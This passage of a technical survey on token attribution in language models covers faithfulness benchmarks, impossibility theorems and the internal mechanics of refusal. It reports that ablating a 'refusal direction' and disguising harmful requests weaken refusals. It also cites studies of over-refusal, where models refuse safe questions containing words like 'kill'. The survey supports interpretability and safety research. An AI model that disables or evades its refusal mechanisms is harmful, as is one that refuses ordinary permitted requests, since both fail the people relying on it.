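$t^{\ell}$ is the target direction at layer $\ell$, $g_\ell$ carries it back through that layer's feed-forward block and attention heads, and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The first term is the residual stream, which passes the direction down unchanged. A token's score $S_i$ is high if its embedding points along the direction that reaches the input layer. Attention requires a convention for dividing credit, and LTP assigns half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. LTP takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. Scoring every token takes one forward and one backward pass.

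The comparison covers three datasets: factual statements for the model to complete (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD v2.0) and film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDb). The experimenters removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. For the passages and reviews, they left the instructions and question intact. These are the combined scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

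| Method | Facts | Passages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Information flow routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
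| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

(DePass, from 2025, splits each internal vector into contributions and carries them forward through the network.)

LTP's lead on facts came from the recovery test. Last-layer attention did slightly better on deletion (5.26 against LTP's 5.79, where lower is better), but its highest-ranked tokens preserved much less of the prediction, with a recovery score of 24.83 against LTP's 33.88. On passages, where the answer depends on a short span, averaging the attention weights came close to LTP and beat every gradient method. The film reviews were harder because the evidence is spread over many words, and no method except LTP scored above 12.

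The ranking of methods depends on the model. On film reviews with Llama 2, averaged attention beat LTP by 31.85 to 26.32, and on facts with Qwen3-4B, DePass beat LTP by 20.50 to 15.83. Integrated Gradients scored 28.42 on facts with Mistral 7B but only 8.63 with Qwen3-4B, barely above the random ranking's 8.12. The comparison omits AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from what is new in LTP.

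Flow routes and rollout did worse than a random ranking on facts, but neither was designed to predict the effect of removing a token. Flow routes show which vectors contributed to the final vector, and the largest contributor can lower the logit of interest, as in the earlier example with three vectors. A token can therefore supply much of the final vector without favouring "Paris" over "London". The tests are also a poor match for gradients, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes rather than the effect of removing whole tokens.

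This defence is partly right, because a low score doesn't refute a flow graph as a description of how a vector was formed. But people often read such graphs as explanations of why the model chose a word, and the low scores count against that use. FlashTrace, which measures contribution in the same way, found most of the relevant tokens in its own tests, so the measure may work better in long texts with a few clearly relevant tokens.

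### Incomplete text and unequal amounts of it

Tests that replace words with zero vectors are hard to interpret because the resulting prompt is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the probability of the original prediction drops sharply, the missing word may have been important, or the unfamiliar input may have caused the drop.

One partial solution is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, instead of always removing the top few. In a recovery test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, a token with a score of 0.9 stays in the prompt 90% of the time. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design gives methods with higher average scores an unfair advantage because they keep more text. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words,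 while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores beat Integrated Gradients on recovery, 0.132 to 0.089, just because the model received more of the review.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep an average of 1.5 tokens out of three. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average to about 1.07 without changing the order of the tokens. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

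With this correction, every method beat random scores on recovery, averaged over five datasets, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. No method was clearly the best. But on deletion, random scores still beat three of the eight methods in one model and two in the other. The advantage over random scores mostly appeared when the test kept or removed more than half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs the surrounding words or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. Their comparisons are fairer, but the input is still unnatural because the tests set embeddings to zero.

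Shilpika and colleagues avoid gaps altogether. To remove the information in one token, they average the response's probability over every token that could stand in its place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one given the rest of the prompt:

$$P(r \mid p \text{ without token } i) = \sum_{v} P(r \mid p_{i \to v})\; P(v \mid \text{rest of } p)$$

where $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt and $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$. Likely substitutes dominate the sum, so the comparison rests mainly on prompts that the model finds natural. However, the full sum has a term for every word in the vocabulary, and an analyst needs a new sum for each token. It also changes the question. If the context already gives the token away, most of the weight falls on the original token, and its score will be close to zero even if the model relied on it.

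### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Attributions need testing because some attractive mathematical properties don't guarantee that they predict the model's behaviour. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley method.

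Suppose a user wants to know whether increasing an input slightly would raise or lower the output, and has only the attributions to go on. A model with one input shows why this can fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2, and compare two models:

$$f_1(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 1\\ 3 - x & \text{if } x > 1\end{cases}$$

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But increasing the input to 2.2 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.8. The attribution depends on the total change from the baseline, but the user is asking what happens near the input.

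Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible if the class of models is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. A rule that uses only the attribution to distinguish two behaviours therefore satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case rates of recognising each behaviour. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can do better than guessing in this sense.

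The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, and attribution methods might work better on a trained network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. On tabular data and images, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing an input would help and whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images they were also close to random guessing.

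The gradient still gives the right answer if the change is small enough, and most attribution methods are accurate for linear models. A complete attribution is still a valid way to divide up the total change from the baseline. The theorem limits only what can be inferred from the attribution itself, so someone can still change the input, run the model again and observe the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this once the question is precise. Deleting a token moves its embedding to the baseline, which is outside the range the theorem covers, so the theorem doesn't directly explain low scores on deletion tests. But completeness doesn't guarantee success on those tests either, as the toy token P showed.

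### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

One way to also test scores for internal components is to compare a fast method's scores with the effects measured by activation patching. For the Mary and John task, LTP's scores for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.80 with the measured effects, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 of them have almost no effect, so their order is close to arbitrary.

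Agreement about single components doesn't show that a set of them can do the task together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, tests whole circuits. It uses Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, with four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%. Activations from a contrasting prompt replace everything outside the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is

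$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right answer and of the contrasting prompt's answer. A circuit that matches the full model has $f = 1$.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that some researchers had used this number to find the components that help with a task, while others had used it to find everything that affects the task, including components that hurt. The benchmark therefore reports two scores. The first is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, where higher is better. The second is the area between that curve and 1, where zero is best. If $f$ is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the first score is 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but the second is 0.5 instead of 0.

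They also trained a small model to solve the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the others. The table gives results on that task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (distance from 1) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (distance from 1) | Llama 3.1 8B (distance from 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
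| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients at several points between the two prompts, did best overall. Activation patching measures each effect exactly, but it did worse than chance on the known circuit. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow. It also tests each connection separately, and the separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change at once.

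Flow routes identified the known circuit about as well as the best method, which supports the view that they trace real structure. But their circuits often failed to reproduce the model's choice between the two names. In Llama 3.1, these circuits were further from the full model than random circuits were. Across all tasks, the circuits from flow routes beat random ones in 8 of 11 combinations of task and model.

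A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a particular variable. When a model adds 17 and 25, it may internally record that the units column carries a one. An experimenter replaces the supposed carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the method has found the right part of the vector, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1, directions trained for this purpose gave the expected answer in 54% of cases on average across layers, selected neurons (here, any single numbers in an internal vector) in 47%, and selected sparse autoencoder features in 38%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons on the benchmark's other tasks either, so having a readable label doesn't make a feature a better place to intervene.

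Other researchers have since improved on the original results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects both helped to find circuits. Methods that can learn nonlinear features produced the largest gains in locating variables.

### Training a model to be attributable

All these tests examine a model after training, and nothing in ordinary training gives it a meaningful response to a missing word. In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed changing the training instead. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the attribution to predict the effect of an intervention within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

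$$\big|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell_y}\big| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit of token $y$ and $\widehat{\Delta \ell_y}$ is the change implied by the attribution. The second, validity, requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model encountered in training. A deletion test with zero vectors fails the second condition for most models, however good the map is.

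Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in text after a random share of the tokens has been replaced by a special mask token, so text with a masked word is the kind of input it was trained on. Just before the output, the model rewrites its internal vector as a sum of about 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger set of unlabelled ones, and a remainder. The logits are a linear function of this sum, so each concept's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly, and removing that contribution changes the logit by the calculated amount.

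The main result is that these constraints reduce performance only slightly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute, and the performance gap did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Larger models also recognised the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

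The evidence for the input scores is weaker. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the change in the logit when the mask replaces it, but they compute it with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The two values can differ, as they did for token P. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model on blends of the mask and the word, which the model never encounters in training. None of the four interpretability measures they report compares the input scores with the effect of masking tokens. All four concern the concepts. One measures how much of a prediction goes through the concept layer, but it counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones.

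## How words in a prompt become a refusal signal

Attribution methods explain a single number, but a refusal can run to several sentences. Researchers can label the whole reply by searching it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", or by having another model classify it, but neither label has a gradient with respect to the prompt. They therefore use a proxy, a quantity that the model computes before the reply begins or in its first few tokens.

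### Stand-ins for a refusal

The simplest stand-in for refusal is the first token of the reply. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) compares the probability of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I" in English, with the probability of all other tokens. The list of refusal tokens differs by language and is drawn from the first tokens that models most often use in reply to harmful prompts but not harmless ones.

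A single token such as "I" is weak evidence of a refusal, since it also opens "I'm happy to help". In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead use the log-probability of "I can't". This phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals in their dataset of 11,000 prompts for Llama 3.2 3B, but its log-probability was a less impressive predictor of which prompts the model refused. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, the refused prompt had the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

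Attribution can also be misleading when its target is based on the first token. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used attribution patching to find the features that made "I" more likely than the first token of a compliant reply. This often picked out features unrelated to refusal, because the target measured only the difference between two words.

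The third stand-in measures how far the residual stream points along a refusal direction, the direction that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. This number doesn't depend on how the model words its refusals, and an analyst can read it from a single position before the reply starts. But the analyst first has to find the direction and show that the model uses it.

### The refusal direction

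Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at every layer for each template token after the instruction. For each layer $\ell$ and position $i$, they subtracted one average from the other:

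$$r_i^{\ell} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x_i^{\ell} \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x_i^{\ell}$$

Averaging smooths out the details of individual prompts, and subtracting removes what the two groups have in common, such as being instructions in English. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). A new prompt with the vector (4, 7) has a projection of 4 onto this direction, closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

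Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, which makes 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusals without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much.

So far this is only a correlation. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and vocabulary, and a direction could reflect those differences without affecting the reply. To test whether the direction affects refusal, Arditi and colleagues both added and removed it. When they added it to the residual stream, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. When they removed the direction from the models' activations, the models refused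 far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction is therefore enough to cause a refusal, and refusal normally depends on it.

The yoga reply also shows why the text of a refusal is weak evidence about its cause. The reply mentioned the risk of injury, but Gemma refused because the researchers had added a vector.

A direction can separate harmful and harmless prompts well and still have little effect on refusal. Habibi and colleagues computed a direction for each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The gap between the two groups of prompts was similar at layer 8 (2.45 standard deviations) and layer 10 (2.39). Adding the layer 10 direction made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless prompts, while adding the layer 8 direction at the same strength made it refuse none.

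### From the key phrase to the end of the prompt

An analyst can trace the refusal direction, but it doesn't show which words produced it. To refuse a harmful request, the model has to recognise the harmful content at or after the words that express it. Attention heads then have to carry that information to later positions, and some components have to turn it into a refusal before the reply starts.

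Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for these stages with activation patching in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. They used pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied the residual stream from the bomb prompt's run into the cake prompt's run, at one position and three consecutive layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused to explain how to make a cake.

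The result depended on the position:

- Before "bomb", the two prompts are identical, so patching had no effect.
- At "bomb", patching caused refusals even in the early layers. This is unsurprising, because the patch supplies the word itself.
- At the question mark, patching had almost no effect in the early layers and its strongest effect in the middle ones. The question mark is the same in both prompts, so the information that caused the refusal must have come from "bomb" through attention.
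- Over the template tokens that follow, the effect weakened, then partly recovered at the last one.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 pairs when they lined up the prompts at the key word. The further a position was from that word, the deeper the layers at which patching worked best.

They then compared two positions on 160 pairs, using Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. In Llama, patching the token just after the key phrase caused a refusal in over 60% of cases at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token of the prompt. When they patched six neighbouring tokens at once, the end of the prompt did slightly better. The prompts were short, though, so the last six tokens often included the key phrase or the token after it.

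Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal just after the key phrase, and that the last token holds a weaker version of the signal. The first conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A patch at the question mark might contain a finished refusal signal, or it might contain only the information that the request is about a bomb, which later layers then use to build the refusal elsewhere. Either would make the model refuse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tests only what is enough to cause a refusal and doesn't identify the attention heads or feed-forward blocks involved.

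The figure for the last token may also be low simply because a patch there directly affects the first token of the reply, while later tokens can still attend to "cake" in the rest of the prompt. With the patch at some positions, the model began its reply with "I'm", as a refusal would, and continued with "happy".

### Harmfulness and refusal

Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a direction computed from these two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmless prompts that a model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. The paper compares the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token, checking whether each of these exceptions resembles refused harmful prompts or answered harmless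 ones.

| Position | Harmless but refused prompts resemble | Harmful but answered prompts resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Harmless prompts that the model answers | Harmful prompts that the model refuses |
| Last template token | Harmful prompts that the model refuses | Harmless prompts that the model answers |

The vectors at the end of the instruction therefore group by harmfulness, and those at the end of the template group by whether the model is about to refuse. Only a few template tokens separate the two positions, and the vectors at both can contain information from the whole instruction.

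Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the instruction, to get a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show that the two directions do different things.

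The researchers therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the output to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it as "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No".

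These results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request, because adding it produced "Certainly", which does not express refusal. The evidence that the refusal direction leaves this assessment alone is weaker. Zhao and colleagues infer it from the unchanged answer about the cake, but a push toward refusal should also produce "No". In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and it is unlikely that this made the bomb seem harmless. The direction may just promote negative replies to any question. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues accept that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words that express refusal.

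If models store the harmfulness and refusal signals separately, training could try to link them. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does this, so that a model is more likely to refuse a request it represents as harmful.

### Tracing the refusal direction back to concepts

Patching and clustering locate the signal but don't identify the concepts that raise it. In a two-week project in 2025, a small team looked for these concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using the refusal direction as an attribution target. They first measured the projection $R$ of the residual stream at the last template token onto the refusal direction at layer 15. They then took the gradient of $R$ with respect to the residual stream ten layers earlier, and multiplied it by the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature:

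$$R = \hat r \cdot x_{\text{last}}^{15}, \qquad g_t = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t^{5}}, \qquad s_i = \sum_t d_i \cdot g_t$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, $g_t$ is the gradient at prompt token $t$, and $d_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes. The score $s_i$ is the rate at which the refusal signal would rise if feature $i$ became more active at every token.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens with gradients (0.2, −0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), and the feature's vector is (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 and 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. The feature's score is their sum, 0.52, and nearly all of it comes from the second token.

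Unlike gradient times input, the score leaves out how active the feature is, so a feature can score highly without being active on the prompt. The ranking measures sensitivity rather than contribution, because it lists concepts that would push the model toward refusal if they were present.

Without steering, Gemma answered all three prompts in the study. The researchers then steered the model with high-scoring features, adding each one at layer 5 while the model processed the prompt. For all three prompts, they found features that made the model refuse.

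| Request | Features used for steering |
|---|---|
| Develop a strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| Run a laboratory experiment on a new kind of bacteria | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Get a client to transfer payment for a service | Scam, hiding, fake |

The new refusals reflected the added features. When the researchers added the infectious-disease feature, the model objected that the experiment could create a "potentially dangerous pathogen". They steered only at the prompt tokens, so the feature seems to have changed how the model interpreted the request. Adding the refusal direction produced refusals with different content. For the hugging prompt, the lowest-scoring features included greetings, farewells and social gestures, which suggest an innocent reading. Randomly chosen features affected the refusal signal less than the top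 features did.

The researchers wrote the three prompts by hand to lie close to the border between answering and refusing, and acknowledged that they were heavily selected. They think the method is sensitive to phrasing and don't expect it to find interpretable features for prompts far from the border. Gradients have this limitation because a small change can change the outcome only when the model is already close to refusing. The study therefore identifies concepts that could turn an answer into a refusal, but doesn't explain why a model refuses a plainly harmful request.

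### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo and colleagues studied plainly harmful requests, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had identified irrelevant features when they used a first-token target, so they shortlisted the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction and applied attribution patching only to these.

Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harm. A few features, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, came up in every category, while others came up only in some. Changing the shared features affected refusals more than changing the others did, even on requests from the others' own categories. The researchers therefore call the shared ones refusal features and the rest harm features.

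If harm features trigger refusal features, suppressing the harm features should weaken the refusal features. The researchers measured the refusal features on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, where they are most active. As a control, they suppressed 100 times as many features, chosen at random.

| Effect of suppression | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, harm features suppressed | 48% | 51% |
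| Fall in refusal features, random features suppressed | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of "I", harm features suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in the probability of "I", random features suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This supports what patching suggested, that the model first detects harmful content and then produces the refusal signal from it. In one example, the most influential harm features were active on the words they described.

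About half of the refusal features' activity survived, so the model must also have other ways of producing it. The shortlist may have excluded some of these because it kept only features close to the refusal direction. If the harmfulness direction is nearly unrelated to the refusal direction, as Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2, many harm features would not have reached the second stage of the search.

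Disguised harmful requests provide further evidence that the two signals are distinct. Yeo and colleagues took plain requests that the models refused and compared them with disguised versions that the models answered. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker in the disguised versions, while the harm features were only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker, so the disguise also affected how strongly that model represented the harm. Zhao and colleagues likewise found disguised prompts with a weak refusal signal but a strong harmfulness signal.

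### Trigger words

Models also refuse harmless requests. "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a program, but Llama 2 chat models sometimes treated questions like it as dangerous. For *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 300 safe questions that contain harmful-sounding words, then checked them by hand. Llama 2 7B refused 45.7% of them, GPT-4 15.3% and Mistral 7B 7.3%.

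To find out why, Shi and colleagues measured the flow from words such as "kill" with the score that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. That score requires a clear prediction to explain, so they asked the models to classify each question as safe or unsafe. In Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, the flow from "kill" to the classification was similar whether the question was about killing a person or a Python process. A system prompt that stressed safety increased the flow in every layer. The researchers concluded that the models use a shortcut, attending too much to harmful words and too little to the rest of the sentence.

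The flow scores don't quite establish this. They are absolute values, so they can't show whether "kill" pushed the classification toward safe or unsafe. In both questions, "kill" comes before the words that determine its meaning, so its vector is the same in both and the flow should be somewhat similar. The models were also classifying sentences, which may not work the same way as refusing to answer them.

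Shi and colleagues also computed the perplexity of five typical refusals as replies to safe questions. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. For Llama 2 7B, the safety prompt lowered the perplexity of these refusals from 83.0 to 21.9.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested the effect of single words by changing them. They ran each prompt at least ten times on each of eight newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and used another model to judge which replies were refusals.

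One experiment used harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused only some of the time. Inserting an unrelated harmful word raised the refusal rate by 31 percentage points at the start of the prompt, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end. These figures cover only cases in which the model could identify the word that didn't belong when asked in a separate chat. Across all eight models, adding such a word to the end of prompts that the models had previously answered raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 points.

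However, inserting a word may change what the prompt appears to ask for. When the researchers added strongly triggering words to harmless prompts, the models treated the word as part of the request in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test. In harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym without harmful associations lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points.

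### How a trigger word acts

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether different harmful words act on the model in the same way. They added 24 harmful words to each of 96 prompts, and compared each with a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden" for "bomb". For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, the effect on the residual stream just before the reply is

$$D_{pw} = h_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}}$$

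Subtracting the neutral version removes the effects of the prompt itself and of adding any word. Averaging over all 2,304 combinations gives the shift that harmful words have in common. For 21 of the 24 words, the word's own average shift pointed in a similar direction to this common shift, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96. In all eight models, adding the common shift increased refusals and subtracting it reduced them, with larger amounts having larger effects.

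This direction resembles the one that Arditi and colleagues computed, but it comes from changing one word rather than comparing different requests. The researchers used it to score 71,583 English words by how far each pushed Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, and words for a style of writing scored lowest. They then tested 40 words from across the list on new prompts. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusals was 0.92 in this model. In the other seven models, each with its own list, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

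In Qwen3.5-4B, the only model in which Zhang and colleagues examined the mechanism, the last positions of the prompt did not attend more to "bomb" than to "garden", as they should have if excessive attention to harmful words caused the shift in the refusal signal. Heads that read the word directly from those positions contributed 1% of the shift, and late feed-forward blocks contributed 73%. Attention must still have carried the word's influence to those positions, perhaps through other tokens. A head can also copy different content from two words that it attends to equally.

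The makeup of the shift also changes between the added word and the end of the prompt. At the added word's position, 70% to 88% of the difference between a harmful word and its neutral partner was specific to that word, and this difference barely predicted refusals. At the end of the prompt, from layer 12 onward, the part shared by all harmful words was larger than the part specific to each word. The model thus seems to turn many different words into one common signal late in its processing.

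Single words do change refusals in these newer models, as Shi and colleagues found in older ones. Their explanation, that the models attend too much to those words, is less well supported. However, the two groups studied different models and tasks, so the older models may have worked differently.

### How training creates triggers

Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. Much of the wording in those requests is harmless, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models learn to associate this wording with refusal too.

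To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests so that only the harmless parts remained. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused and trained it on the original harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary instructions paired with answers. Its refusal rate on the harmless rewrites rose from 4% to 71%. The rate was lower for looser paraphrases of the rewrites, falling to 45% for those furthest from the original wording.

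Xue and colleagues found a matching pattern in the internal vectors of a Llama 2 model that they had trained only on refusals. The harmless prompts it refused lay closer to the rewritten requests than the ones it answered did. Changing the training data gave more direct evidence than this correlation. When the researchers replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests based on the rewrites, the Llama 3 model's refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. But it also failed to refuse 8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 1%. No ordinary assistant refuses nearly every mathematics problem, so these effects are probably this large because the safety training was unusually crude.

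The wording of the refusals may matter as well as the wording of the requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on a fixed opening sentence refused more harmless prompts than models trained only on the reasons for refusing, even when the fixed sentence was neutral and didn't mention safety. A model can easily learn to associate a repeated opening with particular words in the request.

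At least some false refusals seem to arise late in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the instruction, harmless prompts that a model went on to refuse still clustered with other harmless prompts. They used these clusters to build a detector, which was better at recognising such prompts as safe than a separate model trained for the purpose.

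## Attribution graphs of refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The work on refusals described so far used open models. Anthropic's researchers have used attribution graphs to study refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike a single refusal direction, these graphs can show steps between the words of a request and the start of the reply. Each graph explains one output token, with attention patterns held fixed.

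### Bleach and ammonia

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic chloramine gas when mixed. The model refused. It would write an advertisement for either substance alone, so neither word triggers a refusal by itself.

Scores for individual tokens would explain little here. Suppose the refusal signal is 1 when the prompt contains both words and 0 otherwise. Removing either word lowers the signal by 1, so each word gets a score of 1. The scores would be the same whether the model had recognised a toxic mixture or had just learned to refuse any prompt containing both words.

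The researchers used the first token of the reply, "I", as the attribution target, because Anthropic trained the model to open refusals with "I apologize". Working backward from it, they found this chain:

1. Features that promote "I" at the start of a refusal raise the token's logit.
2. Features for an assistant refusing a request activate those.
3. "Harmful request" features activate the refusal features.
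4. Features for the dangers of mixing bleach, ammonia and related household products activate the "harmful request" features.
5. Features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate the danger features.

Features for human-assistant conversations also feed into the chain. Lindsey and colleagues describe the boundaries between the groups in the middle as fuzzy. The graph also contains features for an assistant warning a user, which the assistant and refusal features suppress. The researchers suspect that training made the standard apology so strong that it displaces a warning, which would otherwise be a suitable reply.

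The researchers then suppressed three groups of features in the original model, one group at a time, and generated text by choosing the most probable token at each step.

| Features suppressed | Effect inside the model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the chemicals | Refusal and warning features weaken | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Knowledge of the danger remains | More like a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
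| Human and assistant conversation | The usual refusal weakens and stops suppressing the warning features | An immediate warning |

The first reply includes a late warning because the model could detect the danger again as it wrote. The researchers did not suppress anything at the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own text.

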